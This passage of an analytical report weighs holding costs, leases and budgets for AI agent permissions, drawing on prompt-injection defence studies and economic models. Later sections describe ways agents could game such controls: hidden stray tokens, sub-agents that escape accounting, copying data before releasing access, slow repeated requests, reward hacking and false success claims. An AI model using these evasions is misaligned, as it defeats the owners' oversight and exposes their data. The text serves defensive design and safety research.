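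*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of an enforced budget. Its system counts an agent's tool calls, the calls that change something or contact a third party, and the text tokens the agent uses. It bases the limit for each count on past runs of similar tasks, normally setting it at a level that 95% of harmless runs stayed below. When an agent is about to exceed a limit, the system holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises the limit by half, so a limit of 8 calls becomes 12 and then 18. Separate rules block a call outright if it uses a tool that such tasks don't normally need or goes against the user's request, for example by emailing the wrong person.

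On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, this reduced the share of successful prompt injections from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. These are good results for a limit on accumulated risk, although the outright blocks must have contributed. They don't show whether a planner will economise, because the agent sees no price in advance and learns of a limit only when it reaches it. The risk totals also count what the agent does, so an unused permission adds nothing to them.

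A direct test of a holding cost would give two groups of agents the same tasks, leases and ceilings, let both return permissions early, and show the running charge to only one group. The tasks would need periods when an agent has no use for a permission it holds, like the rest of the coding assistant's day after its six-minute fix. If the agents that saw the charge completed as much work but held permissions idle for fewer minutes, then showing the charge would have reduced idle time beyond what the leases did.

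## When a price beats a limit

A holding cost can only remove unused authority that the existing limits, such as an allowlist, a lease or a ceiling, still allow. The better those limits fit the work, the less a price can improve on them, even if the planner responds to it perfectly.

### The build fix over a working day

The two build-fixing plans that Parkinson and colleagues compared both used leases, but many organisations would start from standing access. Suppose an agent can read and write in one repository for an eight-hour day, and its only job is the twelve-minute fix, with six minutes of diagnosis and six of writing. If reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3, the agent accumulates 480 minutes × 4 = 1,920 units of authority-time. The table compares this total with three tighter arrangements that complete the same work.

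| Arrangement | Minutes of read access | Minutes of write access | Authority-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access for the day | 480 | 480 | 1,920 |
| Both permissions leased for 20 minutes | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| The same lease, ended early for any permission idle for two minutes | 14 | 10 | 44 |
| Read access first, write access when needed, both released at once | 12 | 6 | 30 |

The lease alone saves 1,840 of the 1,890 units that separate the first row from the last, or about 97%.

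The third row adds an idle timeout, which works without a price. The agent requests both permissions at the start, loses write access after two minutes without using it, and requests it again when it is ready to push the fix. It then keeps each permission for two minutes after last using it. This assumes the agent uses each permission at least every two minutes while it needs it. The timeout saves another 36 units, and a planner that reads the prices and acts on them would save the remaining 14.

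A price helps more when the lease is loose and has no timeout. In the five writing jobs used earlier to compare lease lengths, perfect early release would save 612 of 900 units of authority-time with 60-minute leases, but only 117 of 405 with 15-minute leases. Prices and short leases are therefore partly substitutes, and an organisation that can easily shorten its leases should probably do that first.

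The study that Parkinson and colleagues propose would not fully separate the effect of prices from the effect of leases. It has four conditions: no signal, an instruction to prefer least privilege, visible costs without enforcement, and visible costs with an enforced budget. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of seeing costs from the effect of having to stay within a budget. But no condition uses leases without prices, so the leases could be the cause if authority-time fell under the enforced budget.

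### A task that never changes

Suppose an agent's only task all day is to summarise new issues in one repository. It needs one read permission for 480 minutes, which is 480 units of authority-time. An allowlist with only that permission gives the same total, so a price could lower the total only by stopping the agent from working.

More generally, if the work needs permission x for n(x) of the t(x) minutes the agent holds it, then

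authority-time = Σ w(x) · n(x) + Σ w(x) · (t(x) − n(x)).

The first sum is what the work requires, and the second is excess. A price can usefully reduce only the excess, which a correct list for an unchanging task already reduces to zero. Under elastic least privilege, the owner would put this agent's one permission in the free baseline, which amounts to an allowlist.

The excess reappears when needs change partway through a task. An exact list for the build fix, in force for exactly twelve minutes, still includes write access during the six minutes of diagnosis, which adds 3 × 6 = 18 units of excess. Using one list for many different tasks creates a much larger excess, so a price can help most there.

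### Weitzman's comparison

In the standard economic analysis of prices and limits, *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked whether a regulator should control an activity such as pollution by setting a price or ordering a fixed amount. If the regulator knows everything, the choice makes no difference, because every price leads to some amount that the regulator could order directly. The choice matters when the regulator has to decide before learning something that the firms will find out, such as the cost of cutting their emissions.

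Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, give a clean version of Weitzman's result. In slightly simpler notation, it is

Δ = σ² (c − b) / (2c²).

For an agent's permissions, the symbols can be read as follows:

- Δ is the expected advantage of a price over a limit, so a positive value favours the price.
- σ² is the variance of the owner's error about what one more permission is worth to the task.
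- c is how fast that worth falls as the agent gets more permissions.
- b is how fast the harm from one more permission rises as the agent holds more.

Suppose an owner expects an agent to need ten permissions, but an extra permission is worth 4 units more than expected on half the tasks and 4 units less on the other half, so σ² = 16. Let c be 2. Under a limit, the agent always holds ten permissions. Under a well-chosen price, it holds twelve on the demanding tasks and eight on the easy ones, which adds an average of 4 units of value per task.

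The flexibility also adds harm, because going from ten permissions to twelve adds more harm than going from ten to eight removes. If harm rises gradually, with b = 0.5, the extra harm averages 1 unit and the price is better by 3 units. If harm rises steeply, with b = 6, the extra harm averages 12 units and the limit is better by 8.

Read access to similar repositories fits the first case, because each additional repository exposes about as much as the one before, and the owner often can't tell in advance which ones a task will need. Dangerous combinations such as the lethal trifecta fit the second, because the harm jumps when a session gains the last part. Weitzman gives the similar example of a river that becomes unfit for swimming once pollution reaches a certain level. He also describes a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for planes would find the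 cheapest ones but might not attract enough, so the organisers should order the number they need.

An owner can use both a price and a limit. Weitzman gives the example of a fishery with a quota for a large lake and a price for a small pond, because costs behave differently in the two. By the same logic, an owner could set a ceiling on combinations of permissions and charge for everything below it.

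### Where the comparison is weaker for agents

Weitzman's producers maximise profit, so they respond to a price in a predictable direction. Weitzman adds that limits become more attractive when the strength of that response is uncertain. This counts against prices for agents, because the strength of the response varies so much between models. In the tool-choice experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, cost notes cut premature selection by about a quarter on Qwen3-30B-A3B and by more than two-thirds on DeepSeek-v3.2.

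A second difficulty is that an agent may want a permission most when granting it is most dangerous. The formula assumes that the owner's errors about need and about harm are unrelated. Weitzman shows that limits gain an advantage over prices when need and harm rise together, although Pizer and Prest, writing about environmental policy in 2016, said nobody had shown that this matters in practice. But for agents the connection is clear, because a planted instruction raises both the agent's demand for access to private repositories and the harm it can do with that access.

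Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), which borrows Weitzman's title, examines this problem with a wider choice of prices. Weitzman's regulator can set only one price. Other economists objected that a price schedule that rises with the harm could do better than a limit, and the multiplier in elastic least privilege is a step towards such a schedule. Kang's regulator can use any schedule, and knows how strongly people want a good and how much harm it does on average, but not whether the people who want it most cause more harm or less. For the best worst-case result, the regulator should cap each person's use. A uniform tax can be better if the regulator knows that the keenest users tend to be less harmful.

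When an agent asks an issuer for access to a ninth private repository, the request may come from a demanding task or from a planted instruction, and the agent may be equally willing to pay in both cases. Kang's worst-case standard suits agents that read strangers' messages, because an attacker will look for the worst case. For an agent that reads only its owner's files, the average result is probably a fairer guide, and a price has a better chance of beating a limit.

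An issuer can also revise a limit in seconds, while a pollution standard may stand for years. Weitzman notes that the choice between prices and limits stops mattering if regulators can adjust either one continually. Progent comes fairly close to continual adjustment because it can narrow an agent's rules after each tool call. A price keeps its advantage only when the planner has information that the issuer can't infer from the planner's requests.

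The charge in elastic least privilege combines a price with a limit, because the agent pays from a budget whose size somebody else has fixed. A taxed factory, by contrast, can pollute as much as it is willing to pay for. The scheme is closer to a proposal by J. H. Dales, which Weitzman discusses, for the government to fix total pollution and let a market divide it up.

### Keeping a permission that the agent may need again

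After pushing its fix, the agent may have to write again if the tests fail. It can keep write access and go on paying, or release it and perhaps have to ask for it again. Suppose keeping access costs 9 units a minute and asking again would cost the equivalent of 45 units, including the delay and any surcharge.

Computer scientists call this kind of choice the ski-rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how many days the trip will last can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for B. In hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of B and the number of days. A simple rule is to rent until one more day would bring the total rent to B, and then buy. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) gives the cost of this rule on a long trip as 2B − 1, so the skier never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost.

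For the agent, keeping access is like renting, and paying to ask for it again is like buying. The equivalent rule is to keep write access until the total charge for holding it equals the charge for asking again, which takes 45 / 9 = 5 minutes, and then release it.

| When the agent next needs to write | Keep access | Release at once | Keep for five minutes, then release |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 minutes | 18 | 45 | 18 |
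| After 12 minutes | 108 | 45 | 90 |
| Never, and the task ends after 12 minutes | 108 | 0 | 45 |

In the first two rows, the five-minute rule costs at most twice as much as the better of the other two plans. That guarantee fails in the last row, because an agent that never needs the permission again never has to pay to get it back. An agent should therefore release access sooner than it would under the skier's rule. Keeping it for another minute is worthwhile only if the chance of needing it within that minute is above 9/45, or 20%.

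Skiers can do better on average by choosing at random which day to buy. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (2025) gives an expected cost of at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the best possible. It also covers a version in which the single payment reduces the rent without ending it, much as an agent might give up write access but keep read access. If a is the share of the running charge that remains, the best ratio is e/(e − 1 + a). If neither permission carries a surcharge, dropping write access and keeping read access leaves a quarter of the charge, so a is 1/4 and the ratio falls to about 1.38.

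An issuer can apply the five-minute rule as an idle timeout. The planner can improve on this only if it can forecast its own needs. Suppose it knows that the tests take four minutes and fail a third of the time, and that it will need write access again only if they fail. Keeping write access during the tests costs 4 × 9 = 36 units, while releasing it and requesting it again after a failure costs 45 × 1/3 = 15 on average, so the planner should release it at once. The timeout would have kept it for all four minutes. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) develops rules for using such forecasts while limiting the loss when they are wrong.

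Even a rough forecast can help. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* includes a result for a skier who knows only the average length of a trip, μ. If μ is small enough compared with the break-even point, B, the ratio falls to 1 + μ / (2B(e − 2)). With an average wait of one minute and a break-even point of five minutes, the expected cost is at most about 14% above the best possible.

### When a surcharge rewards holding on

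The surcharge on repeated requests in elastic least privilege can give the agent the wrong incentive. The effect is small if the agent makes no other requests, but the surcharge counts every recent request, including those for other permissions.

Suppose the agent got write access early, with a surcharge factor of 1, and has since made several unrelated requests. The factor for a new request might now be 3, about what the eighth request reached in the proposal's attack example. The issuer fixes the factor when it makes a grant, so the access the agent already has stays at the old rate. If the agent expects to write for another six minutes, asking again costs extra because of the higher factor, though less so the longer it waits, because the surcharge halves every 30 minutes. The break-even gap g, in minutes, satisfies

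g = 6 × 2 × 2^(−g/30),

which gives about 9.6 minutes. For any shorter gap, the cheapest plan is to sit on unused write access. This adds up to 29 units of authority-time, almost as much as the whole careful build fix.

The issuer could avoid most of this by charging the old factor when an agent takes back a permission it recently released. An agent under an attacker's control would gain little, since it could have kept the permission at that rate. The surcharge would still apply to permissions the session had never held, which is where it slows an attack.

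### A gate with a penalty

In June 2026, Iyer and Suresh Babu tested a limit combined with a price. Their system, risk-aware causal gating, chooses which tools a planner can see. It uses risk penalties to pick a route to the goal, but the planner doesn't see the penalties and isn't charged for them.

Every tool has a description of the facts it requires and the facts it produces. A risky tool also has authorisation facts that must be true before the planner may see it. For example, an agent can't see the tool for sending email until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. At each step, the system works as follows:

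1. It searches for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk penalty.
2. It takes the next tool in that sequence and hides it if it is risky and its authorisation is missing.
3. If this leaves nothing to show, it offers the least risky tool that can supply the missing authorisation. If no trusted tool can, it stops and asks for outside help.

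The setting λ determines how many extra steps the system will accept to avoid a risky tool. Suppose a safe route takes L(safe) steps, and a shorter one takes L(risky) steps and includes one high-risk tool with a penalty of 4. The safe route wins when λ is above

λ* = (L(safe) − L(risky)) / 4.

A three-step route therefore beats a one-step deletion once λ exceeds (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. In the benchmark's worst case, the safe route is five steps longer than deletion and the threshold is 1.25. In the tests, the switch to the safe route came between 0.5 and 1.

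The benchmark had 182 tasks and 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent was authorised to use it. To make the test as hard as possible, Iyer and Suresh Babu used a simple program as the agent. It obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the tool.

| Tools the agent can see | Tasks completed | Risky tools visible per step | Planted instructions that worked |
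|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 26.00 | 100% |
| Any tool whose required facts are available | 100% | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next tool on the shortest route, with no gate | 100% | 0.20 | 25% |
| Gate and penalty, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Gate and penalty, λ = 2 | 100% | 0.18 | 0% |

The gate stopped every attack at every setting of the penalty λ, so the penalty made no difference to safety, but it did determine whether the agent finished its work. When λ was too low, the system chose a risky shortcut, the gate blocked it, and the agent got stuck on half the tasks that required authorisation. When λ was higher, the system found a longer route that the gate allowed. A price might similarly help a planner by steering it away from plans that a limit would block.

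Iyer and Suresh Babu repeated the test on the 80 harder tasks with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. The gate reduced the share of successful attacks from 25% to zero for every model, and used about 17% more tokens. The rate without the gate was the same for every model because they built the benchmark with an exploitable shortcut in 20 of the 80 tasks, so it doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed elsewhere. The gate also protects only if attackers can't fake an authorisation. When planted text could mark a recipient as confirmed, the success rate returned to 25%. The gate also doesn't stop the misuse of a tool that has been properly authorised.

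### Charging for effects across a fleet

The Irreversibility Budget, which Mohammadi described in August 2026, charges for what agents do instead of the permissions they hold.

In the simulation of purchasing agents, each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often. The company will tolerate $250,000 of exposure a day, meaning money it couldn't get back by cancelling or recovering purchases. A typical order is about $15,000, and the company can recover 75% of an order on average. The supplier's price alert makes each agent a hundred times more likely to propose an order at any given moment.

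When agents are checked only individually, total exposure grows with the fleet. It stays within the company's fixed limit with 10 agents, but reaches 2.4 times the limit with 50, 9.7 times with 200 and 48 times with 1,000. When the agents share one budget, exposure settles at about 0.48 times the limit for every fleet size. This is because Mohammadi's system charges 52% of an order's value, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases, while the average loss is only 25%.

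The shared budget allowed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the burst during it. Once the budget was spent, even ordinary orders had to wait for the next refill. Letting an outside authority approve a limited number of exceptions restored 93% of later work but added $75,000 of recorded exposure. Doubling the budget also let more orders through, but exposure then exceeded the company's limit in up to a third of runs.

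Simpler controls did worse. A circuit breaker, which halts all the agents when losses reach the limit, let exposure reach 2.2 times the limit when its information arrived late. In another test, attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. The individual checks allowed all of it, while the shared budget allowed $459,000 no matter how finely they split it.

Weitzman's analysis helps explain why fleets are difficult to control with separate prices. A price works better when many producers have independent costs, because those with high and low costs adjust in different directions. If their costs rise and fall together, they behave like a single large producer. Agents often act alike in this way. Mohammadi found that when agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction in AgentDojo runs, on average 84% of them took the same outside action.

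A holding cost would not have prevented the purchasing failure. Each agent had a good reason to hold permission to buy, and the harm came from all of them using it at once.

### Too cheap and too expensive

Mohammadi also tested what happens when the prices are wrong. At half the correct charge, real exposure exceeded the company's limit in 32% of runs, while the account showed nothing unusual. At four times the correct charge, people would notice the error because the agents could complete only 5% of their proposed orders by value.

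Prices that are right on an ordinary day can be too low in a crisis. When the price alert also cut the recoverable share of each order from 75% to 25%, exposure exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charges helped only if the system detected the crisis almost immediately. In a 50-step burst, a delay of five steps still left 39% of runs over the limit, and a delay of ten was no better than never detecting it. The budget also failed when colluding agents falsely labeled final transfers as refundable, with 77% of runs going over.

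A holding cost that is too low would be even harder to detect than a purchase charge that is too low. After a purchase, the company eventually learns how much money it lost and can compare that with the charge. An idle permission usually causes no loss, so an underpriced one looks the same in the records as a correctly priced one until somebody misuses it.

Labels can easily make the price too low. In the tool-choice experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, the independent rater disagreed with 27 labels, and in 20 of those cases the label was "write" and the rater chose "administer". With weights of 3 for "write" and 9 for "administer", an agent would pay a third of what the rater's label implies. Iyer and Suresh Babu had two people label each tool and used the higher-risk label whenever they disagreed, which is a sensible precaution because it is hard to notice when a price is too low.

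Setting every price high sends more requests to the owner. Each approval tops up the budget, so a tired owner can end up giving the agent more authority.

In Weitzman's model, only the centre knows the benefits of control, and each producer knows its own costs best. Similarly, in an organisation that runs agents, the security team can better judge how much damage a permission could do, while the planner may have better information about what its next step requires. This suggests that the security team should set the ceilings and the relative prices. The owner of the work can choose the size of the budget, much as Iyer and Suresh Babu keep the risk labels fixed and let each operator choose λ.

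As with the tool labels, neither the agent nor a tool's maker should have final authority over prices. Mohammadi would calculate every charge outside the model, from specifications that somebody else can audit.

Weitzman also gives a reason to keep expectations modest. If prices were generally the better way to control activity inside an organisation, competing companies ought to use them internally, but he found that they almost never did. Ford and General Motors had tried internal prices on a small scale about a decade earlier and gone back to ordinary planning. Software now makes the accounting much cheaper, but somebody still has to get the prices right. Complaints from owners and stalled tasks will reveal prices that are too high, but to find prices that are too low, the security team has to stage attacks and measure how much authority the agent can afford.

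## Whether agents would learn to game the charge

An agent that minimises its charge will take the route through a task with the lowest charge, which may not be the one that uses the least authority. If the issuer has set the wrong charge for a tool, or doesn't know about a credential, the agent can lower its charge without giving up any authority. How likely it is to find such a route depends partly on whether its training has taught it to look for one.

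### Seeing a cost and learning from it

Charges that a model only sees in its context don't change its weights, so it is the same model after the task as before. It might still carry a lesson forward if it keeps notes between tasks. It may also have habits, such as working around obstacles, that come from earlier training rather than from the charge.

Putting the charge in the training reward is different, because training can teach a model to avoid the charge. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without completing the intended task. Known examples include deleting the tests that grade a program and ending the program early with a signal of success. A reward only partly specifies what the developer wants, so training reinforces these exploits as well as real solutions. Suppose a model in training finds a stored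 token that the issuer doesn't know about. It can finish the task without being charged and score higher than it would by taking out a lease, so training makes it a little more likely to look for stored tokens next time.

An agent under an attacker's control has no reason to keep its charges down, so only the limits that the issuer enforces can restrain it. Even with those limits, the attacker can learn from one attempt to the next.

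### Authority outside the accounts

An agent can avoid a charge by having something else hold the permission. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how this can happen when an agent copies or modifies itself. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend 100 units and creates two successors, each with the same allowance. Each successor passes every check on its own, but together they can spend 200 units. If one can read sensitive data and the other can send data out, together they can also send sensitive data out, which nobody authorised. And if someone restores an old copy of the agent, the copy may get back a budget that the agent has already spent.

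Zhu and Wang propose a ledger, kept outside the agents, that covers all of an agent's descendants together. If an agent has spent 40 of its 100 units, its successors share the remaining 60. A restored copy gets a new identity but doesn't get back the units already spent. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases. Their proofs assume that the ledger records every descendant and that every protected action passes through it.

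Elastic least privilege similarly makes sub-agents share their parent's budget and session record. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how this would work when the agents have different owners. If a coding assistant asks another company's agent to read a file, the other company may pay for the access while the assistant's bill stays the same.

Tool servers create a similar gap, because a server can use everything its credential allows even if the agent has paid for only one operation. Making credentials expire with each lease doesn't help with a token that a server kept from earlier, or one left on the user's machine, as in the Railway deletion. Parkinson and colleagues exclude undeclared credentials from their threat model and treat the difference between issued and actual authority as a research question. A charge could make this problem worse, because a planner that ignores privilege has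 no reason to prefer a stray token to a leased one until a holding cost makes the leased one more expensive.

The agent may also copy data and then release the permission it used to read it. Suppose it needs the code in a private repository for an hour. At 3 units a minute, before any surcharge, the charge is 180 units if the agent keeps read access for the hour, but only 6 if it copies the code in two minutes and then releases the access. Authority-time falls from 60 units to 2, but the agent still has the code. Releasing access early does help somewhat, because the agent can't read files added later. The ceiling also restricts where the agent can send the copy, unless the data passes to a program that the issuer doesn't track.

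### Wrong labels and patient requests

Calculating charges outside the model stops the planner from changing a tool's label, but the planner can still benefit from a wrong one. Suppose six tools with administrative power can all do a job, and each has a 10% chance of being labeled "write" by mistake. The chance that at least one is mislabeled is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. An agent that always picks the tool with the lowest charge would therefore be undercharged for nearly half of such jobs, even though only a tenth of the labels are wrong.

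The proposed check of labels against each tool's declared scopes and code should catch many honest mistakes. It will be less reliable when a tool's maker hides the code and understates what the tool does. Colluding agents did something similar in the simulation of the Irreversibility Budget, where they misdeclared the effects of transfers.

An agent could also split a large request into small ones and return each permission before asking for the next. Splitting the request would not reduce the charge if the agent kept everything it obtained. In the proposal's attack example, the agent kept every private repository it opened, and its budget covered only eight. If it instead requested one every five minutes, copied the code in two minutes and released the access, the surcharge factor would level off at about 3 under the example's settings. The charge for each repository would then be about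 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 units. The budget refills by 25 units every five minutes, so the agent could read all 48 private repositories in under four hours without running out of budget.

This slower attack would accumulate 48 × 2 = 96 units of authority-time, less than the 117 in the original example, but would expose six times as many repositories. The ceiling would still stop the agent from publishing the code. Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing the issuer with a model checker, a program that tries every sequence of requests up to a certain length, to find the pattern that gives an attacker the most private data. Independently of the price, an owner could also cap the number of private repositories a session may open, counting those it has already given back.

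### Empty budgets and unfinished work

An agent hijacked by prompt injection can drain the budget to block legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues class this as an attack on availability, not a safety failure, and note that an empty budget during an unrelated task would alert an auditor. But an empty budget also triggers a request for the owner's approval. If owners usually approve, the agent loses little by running out and has less reason to conserve its budget.

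An attacker could try to make a harmful request look routine even when the issuer writes the explanation. Nobody has measured how often owners would approve such a request, and Parkinson and colleagues propose user studies to find out.

An agent can also save budget by doing less of the task, or by using a powerful tool later instead of avoiding it. A developer can counter the first problem by rewarding completed work much more heavily than low authority.

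### Training a model to use less authority

Alexander Tu and Michael Tu took this approach in August 2026, in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 tasks that involved a command line or MCP tools. A broker outside the model scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of risk:

- changing data or settings
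- running code
- reaching outside the environment
- reading secrets
- affecting more than the intended target
- leaving lasting changes

For each kind of risk, the broker took the highest score in the run, subtracted the level the task required, and counted anything left over as excess. If a task required 0.2 for breadth and the agent's broadest action scored 0.7, the excess was 0.5. Repeating the action therefore added nothing to this part of the penalty, although a smaller, capped part counted each step.

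The full reward was

R = 0.60S + 0.20E + 0.10H − 0.20P − 0.75B − 0.05U − 0.05F − 0.12G.

S is success, E is evidence that the agent checked what it needed to, and H is a correct decision to ask a person for help. P is the penalty for excess privilege and B is the severity of actions the broker blocked. U covers long or repetitive runs, F covers malformed actions, and G covers forbidden reads.

A successful run with full evidence and no penalties earned 0.80. If P was 1, it earned 0.60, still far more than an agent could get by doing nothing, so the weights gave the model little reason to leave work unfinished to save authority. If the broker blocked an action with a severity of 1, the reward for an otherwise perfect run fell to 0.05, so an agent that tested the limits lost most of its reward even when it caused no damage.

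The table shows results after the main training and after 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on the situations in ToolPrivBench. "Safe success" means the agent completed the task with the required evidence and no excess authority.

| Test | Before training | After 1,500 tasks | After 400 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success on 500 held-out tasks | 64.4% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Over-privileged selection on ToolPrivBench | 45.2% | 45.0% | 38.1% |
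| The same, with an instruction to limit privilege | 41.2% | 37.9% | 26.7% |

The main training raised safe success by 34 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from completing more tasks, and about 4 came from using less excess authority. Even so, the share of completed runs with excess authority fell from 6.6% to 0.8%. These figures come from the best of three training runs, and the other two reached only about 86% safe success on a smaller test.

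The restraint carried over to 200 tasks of types the model had not seen in training. It completed all 1,020 runs safely, compared with 689 before training. But those tasks used the same broker as the training tasks and a similar interface. On ToolPrivBench, the main training made no difference unless the prompt also told the model to limit privilege. In FORTIS's test of tool choices, the share that were too broad fell only from 43.3% to 40.7%. Much of what the model learned therefore seems specific to its training setting.

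Tu and Tu report no sign of gaming. They included held-out tasks with new wording and content partly to guard against it, and the broker checked each action and the changes it made to files and services. But the same broker scored both the training and the main test, so if the model had learned to use authority in a way the broker couldn't detect, the test would have counted those runs as safe. ToolPrivBench and FORTIS are more independent checks. The model improved less on them, but that could simply be because the tasks were unfamiliar.

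Every tool also remained available throughout, so the model had no permissions to return and no opportunity to hide any.

### Simulated false claims

Su measures gaming more narrowly, as the share of claimed successes that are false. In a simulation of an assistant with thousands of tasks, the gaming rate was 33.3% both under a fixed prompt and when the assistant received a bonus for claiming success. It fell to 14.8% when the system checked outcomes before rewarding the assistant, and to 11.5% under Su's full design, which also controlled the assistant's resources and permissions.

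These rates are consequences of the simulator's settings and not observations of a language model. Su set the chance that the assistant would try to make a false claim at

1 / (1 + e^(−(1.5 − 2.5vq))),

where v is the amount of checking and q is how easily someone can check the task. Without checking, the chance is about 82%. The formula has no term for the bonus, so paying one could not make the simulated assistant more likely to try. In Su's 240 runs with real models, claimed successes exceeded actual ones by a single task. Su notes that those tasks were short and had outside checks, and that false claims may matter more in long jobs where an agent reports on its own work.

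Su also derives a limit on gaming when several independent checks look for false claims. If check k detects a false claim with probability s(k), then

gaming rate ≤ Π (1 − s(k)).

If two checks are independent and detect 60% and 70% of false claims, together they would miss at most 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of them. The same reasoning supports using more than one check on an agent's permissions, provided the checks are independent. If both rely on the issuer's records, both will miss a token missing from those records.

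### Penalising power

Research on AI safety had already considered charging an agent for its power. Attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner develops in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of goals. As Turner explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), a developer might specify a goal such as crossing a room without mentioning everything the agent should avoid breaking. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward for that goal. In simplified form,

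penalty = Σ |Q(a) − Q(nothing)|,

where the sum covers a set of test goals. Q(a) is how well the agent could achieve a test goal after taking action a, and Q(nothing) is how well it could achieve it after doing nothing. An action that makes the agent much more powerful changes many of these values and incurs a large penalty, even if the agent never uses its new power. A holding cost likewise applies to unused authority, but it depends on a list of permissions instead of an estimate of what the agent could achieve.

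Stuart Armstrong's *Appendix* on how a sub-agent could become powerful shows how an agent might avoid the penalty. The argument runs as follows:

1. A robot earns a reward when a robot stands on a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Teleporters line the corridor, and any robot that reaches one can go anywhere from then on. This represents becoming very powerful.
2. The penalty tracks how well the robot could reach a red button, which it can do only by teleporting. Suppose the red button is worth 10 and each turn of delay reduces this by 10%. It is then worth about 7.3 to a robot two moves from a teleporter and 8.1 to a robot one move away. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor and stays two moves from every teleporter.
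3. Before setting off, the robot builds a second robot beside it. Its own distance from the teleporter doesn't change, so it incurs no penalty.
4. The first robot then does nothing, which also incurs no penalty.
5. The second robot walks to the teleporter, becomes powerful and goes to the blue button. The first robot gets its reward, and sooner than by walking if it built the second one quickly enough.

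The penalty covers losses of power as well as gains, but the second robot can keep the first one's prospects constant. In the comments below the post, Armstrong adds that some ways of building a sub-agent would incur a penalty, and that the agent may or may not be clever enough to find one that wouldn't.

If a holding cost applies only to the agent that requested the permissions, a coordinator could release all its permissions and avoid the charge while a sub-agent with a separate account did the work. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of research on low-impact agents, concludes that agents can use sub-agents to get around a penalty for gaining abilities, but not a penalty for losing them. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) suggests that penalties preserving an agent's flexibility might lead it to build only sub-agents it can easily stop or redirect.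 But it also notes that much of the mathematics is unresolved and that an unstoppable sub-agent can be an advantage in some competitions.

Charging for permissions has an advantage over Turner's penalty because the issuer doesn't have to work out who has become powerful. Whenever a sub-agent asks for a credential, the issuer can bill the parent's account. The sub-agent objection then applies mainly to permissions the issuer doesn't grant.

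### GasToken

Ethereum users gamed a scheme that paid them to give back storage and contracts they had created. Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared record and runs programs called smart contracts. Users pay for operations in units called gas, whose price varies. To discourage clutter, Ethereum refunded some gas to anyone who cleared storage or deleted a contract.

A contract called GasToken let users profit from the refunds. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021) explains that GasToken's first version wrote data to storage when gas was cheap and deleted it when gas was expensive. The second version did the same with contracts. Suppose storing useless data takes 20 units of gas and deleting it later saves 10. A user who stores the data when gas costs 1 per unit and deletes it when gas costs 5 per unit spends 20 and saves 50. With these numbers, the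 trade is profitable whenever the price more than doubles.

*Why Do Smart Contracts Self-Destruct?* (2020) says the resulting "useless" contracts go against the purpose of the refund. *EIP-3298*, a 2021 draft proposal to remove refunds, objects that people were using storage as a "battery" for gas, which increased the amount of data the network had to keep. In *EIP-3529*, Buterin and Swende (2021) wrote that the refunds had brought far smaller benefits than expected. They proposed lowering the refunds enough to make the exploits unprofitable, and Ethereum reduced them.

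One participant in a forum discussion, *EIP 3298*, objected that without refunds, users would keep storage occupied permanently and the network would grow even faster. The participant also argued that the trade in gas tokens limited itself, since the supply of one token had fallen from a peak of about 3 million to 1.6 million. Buterin, Swende and Brouwer (2021) conclude in the current version of the proposal, *EIP-3298*, that the refund "has not worked in practice" and favour charging directly for the creation of new storage.

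Elastic least privilege avoids this exploit because it uses a running charge, so an agent that releases a permission stops paying but receives nothing. If an owner added a bonus for releasing permissions, agents could earn it by requesting permissions they didn't need and then releasing them. *Simplified State Storage Rent for EVM Blockchains* (2022) proposes a running charge for Ethereum's storage, alongside the refunds. But GasToken also depended on prices that changed over time, and elastic least privilege has a similar problem, because an agent that obtains a permission before the surcharge rises keeps the lower rate.

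### How likely gaming is

No published study describes a deployed agent facing an ongoing charge for its permissions, so there are no observations of an agent gaming one. The nearest evidence is how models respond to flawed rewards and to restrictions.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that use tools and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, which is similar to tampering with a price or a ceiling. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a related model that had not gone through the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model much more likely to exploit gaps, but the comparison covers only one model family.

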